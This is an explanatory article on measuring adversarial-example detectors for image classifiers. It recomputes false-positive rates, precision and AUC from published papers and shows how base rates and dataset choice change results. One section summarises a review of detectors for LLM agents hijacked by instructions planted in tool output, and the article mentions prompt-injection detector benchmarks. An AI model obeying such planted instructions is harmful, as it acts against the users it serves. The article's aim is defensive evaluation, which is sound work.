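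*Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives enough figures to test both formulas. The detector removes noise from an image by reducing the number of colour levels and, for more complex images, smoothing it. It flags the image if this changes the classifier's label. The detector has no score to compare with a threshold, so it has one operating point instead of an ROC curve, and the main result is an F1 of 96.39%.

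Liang and colleagues tested the detector on 21,673 attacked images and the same number of clean ones. Recall was 95.00% and precision was 97.81%, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.95 × 0.0219 / 0.9781 = 2.13%. Calculating it from F1 gives 2.12%. They also report that the detector flagged 461 clean images, or 2.13%.

That average combines very different results for MNIST and ImageNet. If each attack had as many clean images as attacked ones, as the overall totals suggest, the false-positive rate was 1.0% on MNIST and 6.9% on ImageNet. The rate was about seven times as high on ImageNet, yet the F1 scores, 97.5% and 91.8%, differed by less than six points. The 21,673 clean images include many repeats, because the test set contained only 4,500 digits and 1,489 photographs. All these attacks were static. When Liang and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on MNIST, it succeeded for 67.37%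 of the digits.

They also used F1 to design the detector. In one experiment, they varied the number of colour levels and measured how well the detector caught FGSM attacks on ImageNet photographs. The last column below shows precision, calculated with the formula and assuming that this set was balanced like the final one.

| Colour levels | Recall | Precision | F1 | Calculated FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
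| 2 | 94.35% | 57.51% | 71.46% | 69.7% |
| 4 | 91.26% | 82.05% | 86.41% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 85.15% | 91.28% | 88.11% | 8.1% |
| 7 | 80.71% | 93.54% | 86.65% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 66.84% | 95.27% | 78.57% | 3.3% |

The detector has almost the same F1 with four levels as with seven, but with four it flags more than three times as many clean photographs. Liang and colleagues chose six levels, which gives the highest F1, but an operator who needed a false-positive rate of 5% or less would have had to choose a different number.

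A smaller test on MNIST produced a more extreme result. With unevenly spaced levels, the detector had 94.00% recall and 51.65% precision, which implies that it flagged 88% of clean digits. Its F1 was 66.67%, the same as if it had flagged every image.

### Precision and recall in a 2026 paper

*Provable Adversarial Detection* compares its own detector with several older ones on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images, so the accuracy formula for balanced sets can also be turned round:

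FPR = 1 + TPR − 2 × accuracy.

Against PGD, the paper's own detector has a detection rate of 97.2% and an accuracy of 97.8%, which gives a false-positive rate of 1.6%. Feature Squeezing has a detection rate of 69.9% and an accuracy of 74.4%, which gives a false-positive rate of 21.1%. With both rates known, the paper's detector ranks higher, at least in this static test, because it caught more attacks and raised far fewer false alarms.

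For ImageNet, the class ratio can be checked from the results themselves. If a share π of the test images are attacked, the missed attacks make up π × (1 − TPR) of the test set and the false alarms π × TPR × (1 − precision) / precision. Together these are all the errors, so they must add up to 1 − accuracy. Solving for π gives

π = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − TPR) + TPR × (1 − precision) / precision].

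The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features are from those of clean training images, has a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00 and an accuracy of 50% for all six attacks. These values imply that half the images were attacked (π = 0.5) and that the false-positive rate was 100%. The detector flagged every image, although its threshold was meant to flag 15% of clean training images. Its reported F1 of 0.66 is still higher than Feature Squeezing's for three of the six attacks.

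Feature Squeezing's own threshold was meant to flag 20% of clean training images. Against PGD on ImageNet, it has a precision of 0.65, a recall of 0.82 and an accuracy of 68.9%. These figures are consistent with a test set that is half clean and half adversarial, and they imply that it flagged about 44% of the clean images.

MetaAdvDet is a detector designed to learn new attacks from a few examples. Against an attack that pastes a patch onto the image, it has a reported precision of 0.04 and a recall of 0.45. These figures can't both come from a balanced test set, because the false-positive rate would have to be 1,080%. Even if a detector with that recall flagged every clean image in a balanced set, its precision would be 0.31.

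The accuracy of 45.0% suggests an explanation. Together, the three figures fit a test set in which about 5% of the images were attacked, with a false-positive rate of about 55%. The reported AUC of 0.45 is consistent with this. If this is right, the F1 of 0.08 is mostly due to having so few attacked images, and can't fairly be compared with the other detectors' scores. The same detection and false-positive rates on a balanced set would give an F1 of 0.45, which is still slightly worse than random flagging. A misprint is also possible.

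The new detector's results on ImageNet are harder to convert to false-positive rates. Against PGD, its precision of 1.00 and recall of 0.93 imply a false-positive rate below 1%. Against another attack, PGN, its precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.97 imply about 6% on a balanced set. Those figures imply an accuracy of 95.4%, but the paper reports 96.3%, so the 6% is only approximate. The F1 scores are 0.96 for PGD and 0.95 for PGN.

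*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold for a 2% false-positive rate and then reports precision, recall and F1 on a balanced test set. A reader can use the same formulas to check how close the false-positive rate on that test set came to 2%.

### AUC or a low false-positive rate?

The main objection to AUC is that most of the area comes from false-positive rates that no operator would accept. For detector B, 0.80 of the 0.90 AUC comes from false-positive rates above 20%. Tehabsim and colleagues found that some jailbreak detectors with a high AUC caught few attacks of a particular kind at a low false-positive rate. They recommend reporting the detection rate for each kind of attack at a stated low false-positive rate, and using AUC only as an additional measure of how well the scores rank inputs.

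One argument for AUC is that researchers haven't agreed on the right false-positive rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports detection rates at 1%, 5% and 10%, while *RTD-Guard* (2026), which covers attacks that alter text, treats 10% as low. Researchers doing an early study of a new score may not have a particular application in mind, and the rate they choose can determine which detector ranks first.

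AUC also has less sampling error. With 1,000 clean images, a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on roughly the ten highest scores, and the true false-positive rate could easily be from 0.4% to 1.6%. For detector B, that means a detection rate between 2% and 8%. A test with 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images would measure detector B's AUC to within about 0.015.

For the SPSA attack, *NeuroTrace* reports an AUC of 99.78%, a detection rate of 93.33% at a 1% false-positive rate, and a false-positive rate of 3.33% at a 95% detection rate. These figures, and the reported accuracy and precision, exactly match what 30 clean and 30 attacked images would give if one clean image scored higher than two attacked ones. With 30 clean images, a single false alarm is a false-positive rate of 3.33%, so "1% FPR" would mean no false alarms at all. By the rule of three, the true rate at that threshold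 could be as high as 10%.

More clean images would make the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate easier to estimate, but they would not make AUC measure performance at that rate. Publishing the whole ROC curve easily avoids the disagreement about which false-positive rate to use, preferably with a logarithmic scale for the false-positive rate so that the part below 1% is visible. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, and consider an ROC curve even better.

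Results at a specific operating point also show how much the detector lowers the system's accuracy on clean images, which AUC can't show. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a CIFAR-10 classifier has an accuracy of 92.49% on clean images. With the detector set to a 5% false-positive rate, the clean accuracy of the whole system falls to 88.70%.

AUC is most useful for finding out why a detector has failed. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, the Mahalanobis detector flagged every clean photograph on ImageNet. Its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.55, close to chance, so changing the threshold would hardly have helped. On CIFAR-10, with a different classifier and an attack called AdvAD, the detector flagged about 95% of clean images, but its AUC was 0.88. Its score distinguished attacked images from clean ones, and the threshold caused much of the problem.

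## What a false-positive rate means when attacks are rare

In most of the tests described so far, about half the images were attacked. In ordinary use, attacks may make up one input in a thousand or fewer. When this share, called the base rate, is that low, even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Suppose a share π of all inputs are attacks. The detector correctly flags π × TPR of all inputs and wrongly flags (1 − π) × FPR of them, so

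precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a flag given an attack into the probability of an attack given a flag. With π = 0.5, it becomes the formula for balanced test sets.

Feature Squeezing reports a detection rate of 85.94% at a false-positive rate of 8.33% on ImageNet. On a test set with equal numbers of successful attacks and clean photographs, the detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, would be 91%. If it instead received 100,000 photographs, of which 100 were successful attacks, it would flag about 86 of the attacks and 8,322 of the 99,900 clean photographs. Its precision would then be 86 / 8,408, or about 1%.

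Lowering the false-positive rate would improve precision far more than raising the detection rate. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, precision would rise only from 1.0% to 1.2%. By the precision formula, with the detection rate and base rate unchanged, half of all alarms would be true at a false-positive rate of about 0.086%, and nine out of ten at about 0.0096%. By the rule of three, confirming a rate below 0.086% takes about 3,500 clean images with none flagged.

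Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked the formula on financial data. Their detector scans futures prices for sudden moves that might mark an economic announcement, and official release dates show which detections were real. They ran it on three lists of candidate dates. Precision was 100% on the list where every date had an announcement, 91% on the list where 82% did, and 18.3% on the list where 10.5% did. For the third list, averaging the first two precisions would have given a prediction of 95.5%, while Bayes' rule gave 17.7%. But the Bayes' rule calculation used the third list's own detection rate, about 66%, compared with 90% on the first list. An operator therefore can't assume that a published precision or detection rate will hold for new inputs.

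### Axelsson's argument

The same problem arises in intrusion detection, where software searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagines a small site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, so the base rate is 0.002%. A detector that catches every intrusion still needs a false-positive rate of about 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At a detection rate of 70%, the same false-positive rate gives a precision of 58%.

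Axelsson also treated the log as 100,000 events of ten records each. A false-positive rate of 0.1% then means about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones. One person could perhaps check 100 alarms, but he expected that person to start ignoring them. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. He took them to show that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false.

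He then compared his requirement with published results, using the figures most favorable to the detectors. Several had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, although a few came close to meeting the requirement.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, did the same calculation for a network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011, or about 120 million packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, it produces about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can check about 12 an hour, so the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. This assumes that someone checks each flagged packet separately, and Erbacher accepts that the problem is smaller when a detector examines whole sessions. At 12 an hour, one analyst would need about 700 hours to check the 8,408 flagged photographs from the earlier example.

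Erbacher also found that papers use "false alarm rate" for several quantities. Some use it for the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, which is 8.33% in the ImageNet example, and others for the share of alarms that are false, which is 99% in the same example.

### A detector built for a 0.1% false-positive rate

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) chose a much lower false-positive rate than Xu and colleagues. Their detector protects a classifier that people use through an online account. An attacker who sees only the classifier's labels often has to send many slightly different versions of one image. The detector therefore compares each new image with the same user's earlier ones and flags it if the most similar ones are too close to it.

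They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived in random order. They note that some earlier work used a rate of about 5%, and that a rate below 0.1% may be necessary in practice.

A low false-positive rate matters here because a user can lose their account over a flag. If flags on harmless images were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would give someone who sent 1,000 images a 63% chance of at least one flag. At 5%, the chance would exceed half after 14 images. Real users may also send several photographs of the same thing, which could cause more false alarms than the training images suggest. But the detector has many chances to catch an attack that needs many queries, so making the threshold strict reduces detection less than it would for a detector that judges each image separately.

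### Choosing a threshold from costs

Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. The average cost per input is

π × (1 − TPR) × M + (1 − π) × FPR × F.

Lowering the threshold slightly raises both rates. The extra detections save π × ΔTPR × M, and the extra false alarms cost (1 − π) × ΔFPR × F. The change is worthwhile as long as the saving is larger, so at the best point on a smooth ROC curve

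slope = ΔTPR / ΔFPR = (1 − π) / π × F / M.

At the best threshold, the slope of the ROC curve equals the ratio of clean to attacked inputs times the ratio of the loss from a false alarm to the loss from a miss. Measured ROC curves have steps, so it is easier to calculate the expected loss at every threshold and choose the threshold where it is lowest.

If one input in 1,000 is an attack and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is where the ROC curve has a slope of about 1. That threshold also maximises accuracy on a balanced test set, so maximising that accuracy gives the right threshold only when a miss is worse than a false alarm by about the same factor as clean inputs outnumber attacks. If a miss is only 100 times as bad, the slope should be about 10, which means a higher threshold and fewer flags.

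Whether a fixed operating point is worth using also depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. The ImageNet detector raises 97 false alarms for each true one, so acting on its flags is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 97 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is more than about 6,500 times as harmful, it is better to treat every photograph as an attack, because about one in 6,500 of the unflagged photographs is an attack.

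### When the base rate changes the ranking

In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images. Detecting these images is a different problem from detecting adversarial examples, but the arithmetic is the same. The test set had 1,000 real faces and 1,000 generated ones. A single detector, AIDE-PROGAN, caught 90.1% of the generated faces, and its precision implies a false-positive rate of 0.7%. QUORUM, which combines five scores, caught 96.0% with a false-positive rate of 6.6%. Both had an accuracy of 94.7%.

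The table gives the cost per 1,000 inputs if a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 10.

| Base rate | AIDE-PROGAN | QUORUM | No detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 204 | 133 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 17 | 69 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 66 | 10 |

QUORUM costs less than AIDE-PROGAN only when attacks make up more than about 9% of inputs. When they make up 0.1%, using QUORUM costs more than having no detector.

This comparison keeps both detectors at a threshold of 0.5. Singh and colleagues found that the real and generated images had different JPEG settings, which may have made them easier to tell apart. They also found that AIDE-PROGAN's ROC curve was above QUORUM's, so AIDE-PROGAN would probably do better at every base rate if both thresholds were adjusted. For some detectors, though, the ranking can change even when each uses its best threshold. With the same costs, detector B from the AUC example is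 better than detector A only above a base rate of about 9%.

### Hijacked agents and the mix of clean inputs

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and payment services. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in the text that a tool returns, and the detectors look for signs of this in the record of tool calls. In the test sets that mixed normal examples with attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the examples. None of the evaluations varied that share.

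One of their own detectors had an AUC of 0.879. With a threshold chosen to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data, it caught 77.1% of test attacks at a false-positive rate of 19.2%. If 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision is 0.076, or 12.2 false alarms for every detected attack. Another detector caught fewer attacks, 68.2%, but its false-positive rate was only 4.5%, so its precision at the same attack rate is 0.238.

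A detector that read the full text of each session flagged none of the 825 harmless test sessions. That gives a precision of 1.00, but 825 sessions are too few to rule out a precision of 0.77 at the same 2% attack rate. Abbasi and colleagues also warn that wording alone was almost enough to separate the classes in this dataset, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on other data.

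The mix of harmless sessions also affected precision. The detector with an AUC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are easily mistaken for attacks. Hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless sessions in the test. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 0.117 if none of the harmless sessions were hard negatives and 0.039 if all of them were. Lowering the attack rate from 2% to 0.6% would reduce precision by about the same amount.

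For the same reason, a precision figure for an image detector needs a description of the clean images as well as a base rate.

### If attackers choose when to attack

One objection is that the base rate is never stable, because attackers choose when to attack. Axelsson cites an observation from 1948 that an intruder should try to get past an alarm during a building's normal operation, when the staff are more used to false alarms. An attacker could also send thousands of adversarial examples in an hour and then none for a month.

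This is a good argument against relying on one precision figure. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, recommend reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, and separately for situations where the base rate differs. Applied to three of Feature Squeezing's operating points, this gives:

| Base rate | ImageNet, 85.94% TPR, 8.33% FPR | CIFAR-10, 84.53% TPR, 4.93% FPR | CIFAR-10, 61.88% TPR, 1.28% FPR |
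|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 66% | 84% |
| 1% | 9.4% | 15% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.17% | 0.48% |

During a burst in which one input in ten is an attack, most flags are correct at all three operating points, but when only one input in 1,000 is an attack, fewer than one flag in twenty is correct. The stricter CIFAR-10 threshold gives higher precision at every base rate, but it misses 38% of successful attacks, compared with 15% for the looser one.

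*PIDS-Bench* (2026) makes a similar comparison for detectors of prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that a language model reads. One detector's precision fell from 0.893 when there were nine harmless inputs per attack to 0.070 when there were 999.

A persistent attacker can still get past the detector when attacks are rare. If someone sends the ImageNet system ten images that each fool the classifier, and the detector's misses are independent, the detector has a 78% chance of missing at least one. That chance depends on the miss rate and the number of attempts, not on how many clean images other people send.

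### If a false alarm is cheap

False alarms may not matter much if each one only triggers a second check. Ho and colleagues argue that a detector of fraudulent calls may be allowed more false alarms when an alarm prompts a call back before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call. An image system could likewise run a slower detector only on flagged images. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all.

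A second check on each alarm can greatly increase precision. Suppose it confirms 95% of true alarms and 1% of false ones. In the ImageNet example, precision would rise from 1% to about 50%, while the overall detection rate would fall from 86% to 82%. This assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the detector's. If both make errors on the same difficult photographs, precision will rise less.

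Whether 97 false alarms per true one are acceptable depends on how much harm each false alarm does. If a person checks the flagged images, false alarms take up their time and risk making them stop paying attention. If the system refuses flagged images, it loses accuracy on clean ones. The CIFAR-10 classifier in *A Few Large Shifts* lost 3.79 percentage points of clean accuracy when its detector was set to a 5% false-positive rate. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, that is about 3,800 correct answers lost per 100,000 inputs to stop at most 100 attacks. Refusing flagged images would then be worthwhile only if an undetected attack did at least 38 times as much harm as a lost correct answer.

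## Why results change from MNIST to CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Feature Squeezing's precision differed between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 because its detection rate and false-positive rate differed. Researchers who move from MNIST to CIFAR-10 to ImageNet usually change the classifier and the perturbation budget as well as the dataset, and often the attacks too. Any of these changes can affect either rate, so differences in the results may not be due to the dataset or its scale.

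### What changes along with the dataset

Xu and colleagues describe their Feature Squeezing experiments in enough detail that we can list most of the changes between datasets. In the table, pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the detector's score ranges from 0 to 2.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values per image | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Colour | No | Yes | Yes |
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
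| Classifier | Seven-layer network | DenseNet | MobileNet |
| Accuracy on clean images | 99.43% | 94.84% | 68.36% |
| Average confidence in the top label | 99.39% | 92.15% | 75.48% |
| Largest change to any value by FGSM | 0.302 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| Number of attacks | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Threshold for a 5% false-positive target | 0.0029 | 1.1402 | 1.2128 |

More pixels let an attacker spread a change more thinly, which tends to make it harder to detect, but they can also help the detector. One of Feature Squeezing's filters replaces each pixel with the median of a 3×3 block, which removes much of the detail in a 32×32 image but only the finest detail in a 224×224 photograph. Used alone, the filter needed a threshold of 1.94 on CIFAR-10, where it caught 48.6% of successful attacks, and 1.66 on ImageNet, where it caught 74.9%.

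Colour and shading affect detection rates. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Feature Squeezing's one-bit filter rounds every value to 0 or 1, so it undoes a change of 0.3 to any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. Colour photographs have many intermediate values, and rounding them this coarsely ruins the picture. On its own, the one-bit filter detected 90.3% of successful attacks on MNIST and 1.3% on CIFAR-10.

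With 1,000 classes, many labels are close alternatives, such as similar breeds of dog. The ImageNet classifier had the right label among its top five for 88.25% of photographs, but in first place for only 68.36%. A little smoothing can reorder close alternatives, which raises the scores of clean images. The number of classes also affects targeted attacks. Xu and colleagues ran the L2 version of the C&W attack with two targets, the next class in the dataset's numbering and the least likely class according to the classifier. Reaching the least likely class took a larger change to the image than reaching the next class, by 12% on MNIST, 24% on CIFAR-10 and 54% on ImageNet.

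The number of test images affects only how precisely an experiment measures a detector's true rates, not the rates themselves. The choice of attacks can change the overall detection rate, because that rate is an average over attacks. Xu and colleagues left out DeepFool on MNIST, where it produced unrecognisable images, and JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels, on ImageNet, where their computer ran out of memory. These omissions make little difference here, because averaging over only the eight attacks run on all three datasets gives detection rates of 97.9% on MNIST, 84.0% on CIFAR-10 and 86.9% on ImageNet, all within a point of the published overall rates.

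### Why the threshold rises from 0.0029 to 1.1402

On MNIST, the Feature Squeezing detector flags an image if squeezing shifts more than 0.15 percentage points of probability between classes. The shift has to exceed 57 points on CIFAR-10 and 61 on ImageNet. The detector's score is twice the shift because it counts both the probability that some classes lose and the equal amount that others gain.

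These thresholds depend only on clean images, and especially on how many of them change label when squeezed. If squeezing changes the label from A to B, the score is at least

(lead of A over B before squeezing) + (lead of B over A after squeezing),

where a lead is the difference between the two probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives A 80% and B 10% before squeezing, then A 20% and B 70% afterwards. The leads are 0.7 and 0.5, so the score is at least 1.2. Clean images that change label therefore tend to have high scores.

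The 2×2 median filter, which the detector uses on all three datasets, lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.84% to 89.29%, so at least 5.55% of clean images must change label. The detector may flag only 5% of clean images, so its threshold has to be high enough to let some of the relabeled ones pass. On MNIST, the same filter lowers accuracy by only 0.15 points, and a threshold of 0.0029 is enough. On ImageNet, it lowers accuracy by 4.3 points, but the share of images that change label is probably above 5% there too, because the filter can also correct a wrong label or replace it with another wrong one.

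The threshold also varies when the dataset and classifier stay the same. On CIFAR-10, rounding colours to five bits lowers accuracy by 0.29 points and requires a threshold of 0.33. Rounding to four bits lowers it by 1.73 points and requires 0.79, and the 2×2 median filter lowers it by 5.55 points and requires 1.13. The effect of squeezing on clean predictions explains the high threshold better than CIFAR-10 itself does.

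Attacked images can score close to 2, so a high threshold can still give a high detection rate. But clean and attacked scores overlap more on the colour datasets: the AUC, excluding failed attacks, was 99.44% on MNIST, 95.74% on CIFAR-10 and 94.24% on ImageNet. Most of the fall in AUC is between MNIST and CIFAR-10, although clean accuracy falls much further between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### How much change a given ε allows

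If an attacker changes each of an image's d values by ε, the L2 distance from the original is

√(d × ε²) = ε√d.

An L∞ budget of ε allows an L2 change of at most ε√d, where d is the number of input values. Common L∞ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common L∞ budget | 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| √d | 28 | 55.4 | 388 |
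| Largest L2 change, ε√d | 8.4 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| ε√d for Xu and colleagues' FGSM | 8.5 | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| L2 change they measured | 5.9 | 0.86 | 3.0 |

The common ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 budget in L∞ but 3.5 times as large in L2. The formula closely predicts the measured change on the two colour datasets. It overestimates the change on MNIST, where FGSM altered only 56% of the pixels, mainly because black pixels can't get any darker.

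MNIST attacks also make far larger changes to individual pixels. A budget of 0.3 is nearly a third of the range from black to white, and about 19 times the common ImageNet budget. A detector that looks for unusual pixel values therefore has much larger changes to detect on MNIST. The larger budget is partly a convention, but the MNIST classifier is also harder to fool. The L2 version of the C&W attack looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. When it targeted the next class, the average L2 change it needed was 2.87 on MNIST, 0.29 on CIFAR-10 and 0.67 on ImageNet.

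An equal L2 budget doesn't make the datasets comparable either. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker who saves the image as an 8-bit file can change at most (0.1 × 255)² ≈ 650 values by one step each. That is 83% of the values in an MNIST digit, 21% of those in a CIFAR-10 image and 0.4% of those in an ImageNet photograph.

### The 2017 re-tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Carlini and Wagner tested several older detectors on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same kind of attack, a static, targeted C&W attack that minimises L2. Some results are full operating points, and others are only detection rates or descriptions.

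| What the detector uses | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| A network trained on attacked images (two versions) | About 98% detected | 70% detected at 40% FPR |
| Principal components of the image | Detects the attack | No detectable difference |
| Kernel density | Detects the attack | 80% of attacked images look more normal than their originals |
| Principal components of inner layers, first stage | 62% detected at 37% FPR | 56% detected at 40% FPR |
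| Dropout uncertainty | 75% detected | 95% detected |

The two trained detectors performed very differently on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but Carlini and Wagner don't give a false-positive rate for MNIST. The researchers who proposed these detectors hadn't claimed that they worked on CIFAR-10. Metzen and colleagues designed another trained detector for CIFAR-10, which takes its input from the classifier's inner layers. It caught 81% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 28%, which is better than the other two on both rates but still poor.

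The detector based on principal components failed on CIFAR-10 because it relied on the black border around MNIST digits. Principal component analysis describes each image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much of the variation between training images they account for. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that adversarial examples put unusually large weights on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST and traced it to the border, where pixels are almost always 0. The last 74 patterns consist mostly of these border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation, so an attack that makes the border even slightly grey stands out. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the difference between clean and attacked images disappeared.

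Kernel density estimation, applied here to the classifier's last hidden layer, flags an image when its density is too low. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that 80% of attacked images had a higher density than the originals, the opposite of what the detector assumes. The detection rate can't be worked out from this figure, because the detector compares each image with a fixed threshold, not with its original. Flagging high densities instead might not help much if densities vary more between clean images than between an image and its attacked copy.

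Dropout uncertainty caught 75% of attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, an improvement that surprised Carlini and Wagner. The detector runs the classifier 30 times, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and measures how much the predictions vary. One possible explanation for the improvement is that attacks on CIFAR-10 stop closer to the boundary between two labels, so small random disturbances undo them more often. The false-positive rate might also have been higher on CIFAR-10, but Carlini and Wagner do not report it for either dataset. The 20-point gain is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, as is the 98% for the trained detectors on MNIST.

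The detector based on inner layers performed about equally badly on both datasets. In its original test, which used an older attack on ImageNet, the first of its several stages caught 80% of attacks with no false positives. Because both the attack and the dataset differed, comparing that result with the 62% on MNIST does not show that the detector works better on larger images.

Carlini and Wagner recommend against evaluating a defence only on MNIST. They found that defences tested only on MNIST usually failed on CIFAR-10, in some cases because no accurate CIFAR-10 classifier could be built with the defence.

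### One method on all three datasets

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, from October 2026, tests the same method on all three datasets. The method uses the classifier's margin, the amount by which its highest class score exceeds the second highest. If small changes to an image can move the scores only so fast, an adversarial example close to its original can't have a large margin. In symbols,

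q(x′) ≤ √2 × L × ε − q(x),

where x is the original, x′ the adversarial example, q the margin, ε the L2 budget, and L the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the scores can change.

Nobody can calculate a useful L for most ordinary networks, and a detector doesn't have the original image. The simpler of the paper's two practical detectors therefore makes its own altered copy z′ of each input z, changing it by at most ε in an attempt to change the label. It estimates L from the two images as

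L = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 × ε),

where both margins now refer to the label of z, so that q(z′) is negative if the copy has another label. The detector flags the input if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 × L × ε. Substituting the estimate of L turns this condition into q(z) + q(z′) ≤ q(z) − q(z′), or simply q(z′) ≤ 0. In other words, the detector flags an image when it can change the label itself with a change of at most ε.

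Detection rates are high because a successful adversarial example is always within ε of its original, which has a different label, so a good search should nearly always find a label change. The false positives are clean images that are also within ε of an image with a different label. The table gives the false-positive rate at each L2 budget.

| ε (L2) | MNIST, LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
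|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 29.5% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | 5.0% | 74.8% | 24.6% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 92.7% | 34.4% | 14.0% |
| 1.0 | 17.0% | 99.6% | 54.8% | 25.0% |

Against static BIM attacks, the detection rate was 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it was at least 99.5% with ResNet-50 and at least 97.0% with ViT-B/16. Almost all the difference between datasets is therefore in the false-positive rate, which readers would not see in a table of detection rates alone. CIFAR-10 has by far the highest false-positive rates, although ImageNet has larger images and a hundred times as many classes.

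The precision of these figures also varies. The CIFAR-10 rates come from the full test set, while the ImageNet experiments used 500 photographs, so the 95% margin of error around 9.0% is about 2.5 points. The MNIST rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which would fit a sample of 200 clean digits, where each false alarm adds 0.5 points.

The ranking of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet depends on what the comparison holds equal. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same average change per value takes an L2 budget seven times as large. The comparison can also hold attack success equal. At ε = 0.1, BIM fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier in 20.3% of attempts but the ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50, in only 4.7%. BIM needed ε = 0.5 to fool ResNet-50 in 23.8% of attempts.

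| What is equal | CIFAR-10: ε | CIFAR-10: FPR | ImageNet: ε | ImageNet: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 budget | 0.1 | 29.5% | 0.1 | 9.0% |
| Attack success, roughly | 0.1 | 29.5% | 0.5 | 34.4% |
| Average change per value | 0.1 | 29.5% | 0.7 | 43.5% |

The detector does much better on ImageNet at the same L2 budget, but worse at the same average change per value. The results are similar when the attack succeeds about equally often. Interpolating between the tested budgets gives a false-positive rate of about 31% on ImageNet at an attack success rate of 20.3%. The results match closely because the false-positive rate and the attack success rate both measure how often a small change alters the label. A detector that works differently might not show this match.

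The paper also tried an L∞ version of its second detector on CIFAR-10 and found false-positive rates of 80% at ε = 1.5/255 and 90.5% at 2/255. It attributes these high rates to the geometry of the two norms, and a simple calculation supports this explanation. In d dimensions, an L∞ budget of ε allows L2 changes of up to ε√d, which is 0.33 and 0.43 for these two budgets. Interpolating the detector's L2 results at those values gives false-positive rates of about 79% and 89%, so the two versions perform about equally well even though 2/255 looks small.

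### Does a harder dataset make a worse detector?

The usual argument runs as follows:

1. On a harder dataset, the classifier's predictions for clean images are less stable.
2. Less stable predictions give clean images higher scores, so the threshold must rise to keep the false-positive rate the same.
3. The scores of attacked images don't rise enough to make up for this.
4. The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate therefore falls.

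Feature Squeezing supports the premise about stability when MNIST is compared with CIFAR-10, but not when CIFAR-10 is compared with ImageNet. The 2×2 median filter reduced accuracy by 5.55 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 on ImageNet, although the ImageNet classifier was 26 points less accurate before filtering. A less accurate classifier can still be stable, because it can give a photograph the same wrong label before and after smoothing.

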